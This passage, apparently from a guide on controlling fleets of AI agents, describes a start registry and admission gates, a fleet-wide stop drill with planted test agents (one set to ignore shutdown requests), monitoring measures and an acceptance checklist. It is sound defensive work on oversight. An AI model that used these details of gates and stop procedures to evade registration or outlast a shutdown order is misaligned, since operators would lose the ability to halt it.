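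An expired record can cause problems both before and after an agent starts. The tester registers a harmless agent for two minutes and sets it to run for ten. After two minutes, the supervisor should stop the agent, and the registry should keep the record until the agent has stopped.

The full stop exercise measures the time from the operator's order until the last execution ends. After the operator closes the gate, the starts already admitted take about three seconds, and sending about 2,150 stop orders at 500 a second takes just over four seconds. By default, Kubernetes gives each pod up to 30 seconds to shut down before killing it, so the cluster should be clear in about 40 seconds.

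That result could be misleading, because most of the subagents would finish within a minute or two even if every stop order failed. The tester should therefore plant some harmless agents that would otherwise run for an hour. At least one should ignore requests to shut itself down, and others should run in each cloud account and on a laptop that is asleep. The result is the time the slowest agent takes to stop. If the laptop doesn't receive the order until the next morning, the company should report that time, along with when the agent's credentials stopped working.

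### Measures to watch

| Measure | Definition | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refused starts | Workloads refused per hour, by start path and reason, counting repeated attempts once | A jump after a rule change, or a sudden fall to zero |
| Exemptions in force | Active exemptions, with their age and the number of executions that used them | Any exemption past its end date |
| Records without executions | Records that have said "reserved" or "running" for over a minute with no matching execution | A steady rise |
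| Executions without records | Executions in an independent source, such as each machine's own list, with no matching record | Anything above zero |
| Delay added per start | Time the registry and gate add to each start, as a median and for the slowest 1% | A rise in the slowest 1% |

If refusals fall to zero, either everyone is registering or the gate is off. Submitting an unregistered test workload every hour shows which is true, because a working gate would refuse it. For file-based policies, Kubernetes also counts failed attempts to load new files, so operators can tell when an old rule is still in force.

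Records without executions are normal for the few seconds that a start takes, so the measure ignores anything under a minute old.

With a 20-millisecond registry write and a 10-millisecond webhook lookup, the median delay should be about 30 milliseconds. At 50 starts a second, the slowest 1% amounts to one subagent every two seconds, and an average would not show their delays. The model gateway adds a delay to every call, so the company should measure that separately. Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* describes a latency measure for this and a dashboard that shows refused calls and traffic to unregistered destinations.

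### Acceptance checklist

An assessor from outside the team that built the gates should check them before the company relies on its registry for shutdown. The assessor should choose the samples and, where possible, take the evidence directly from the platforms.

| Item | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The list of start paths is current | The dated list, a month of discovery results and model bills, and an explanation of every mismatch |
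| Every running agent has a record | A comparison of each platform's own list with the registry, run while the assessor watches |
| No agent older than the gate is overdue for a restart | All records marked "registered after start", with their restart dates |
| The gates are enforcing | The live settings for each path, including the failure policy, and the file fingerprint from each API server |
| The gates refuse unregistered starts and admit registered ones | Results for each path, with the number of trials and the machines' own lists, plus a few trials that the assessor chooses |
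| Outages have the effects the company planned | The drill's timeline, and an account of every execution that started without a record |
| An administrator can't quietly remove a gate | The log of the refused deletion, or of the alarm and the time to restore the policy |
| Records last as long as executions | Logs from the test in which the record expired before the agent finished |
| The company can stop everything | The time of the order and of the last execution's end, including the planted agents and any device the order didn't reach |
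| Exemptions are temporary | Each exemption's owner, reason and end date, and the review of the latest emergency start |
| The delay is acceptable | The median and slowest 1% of starts, measured at peak |
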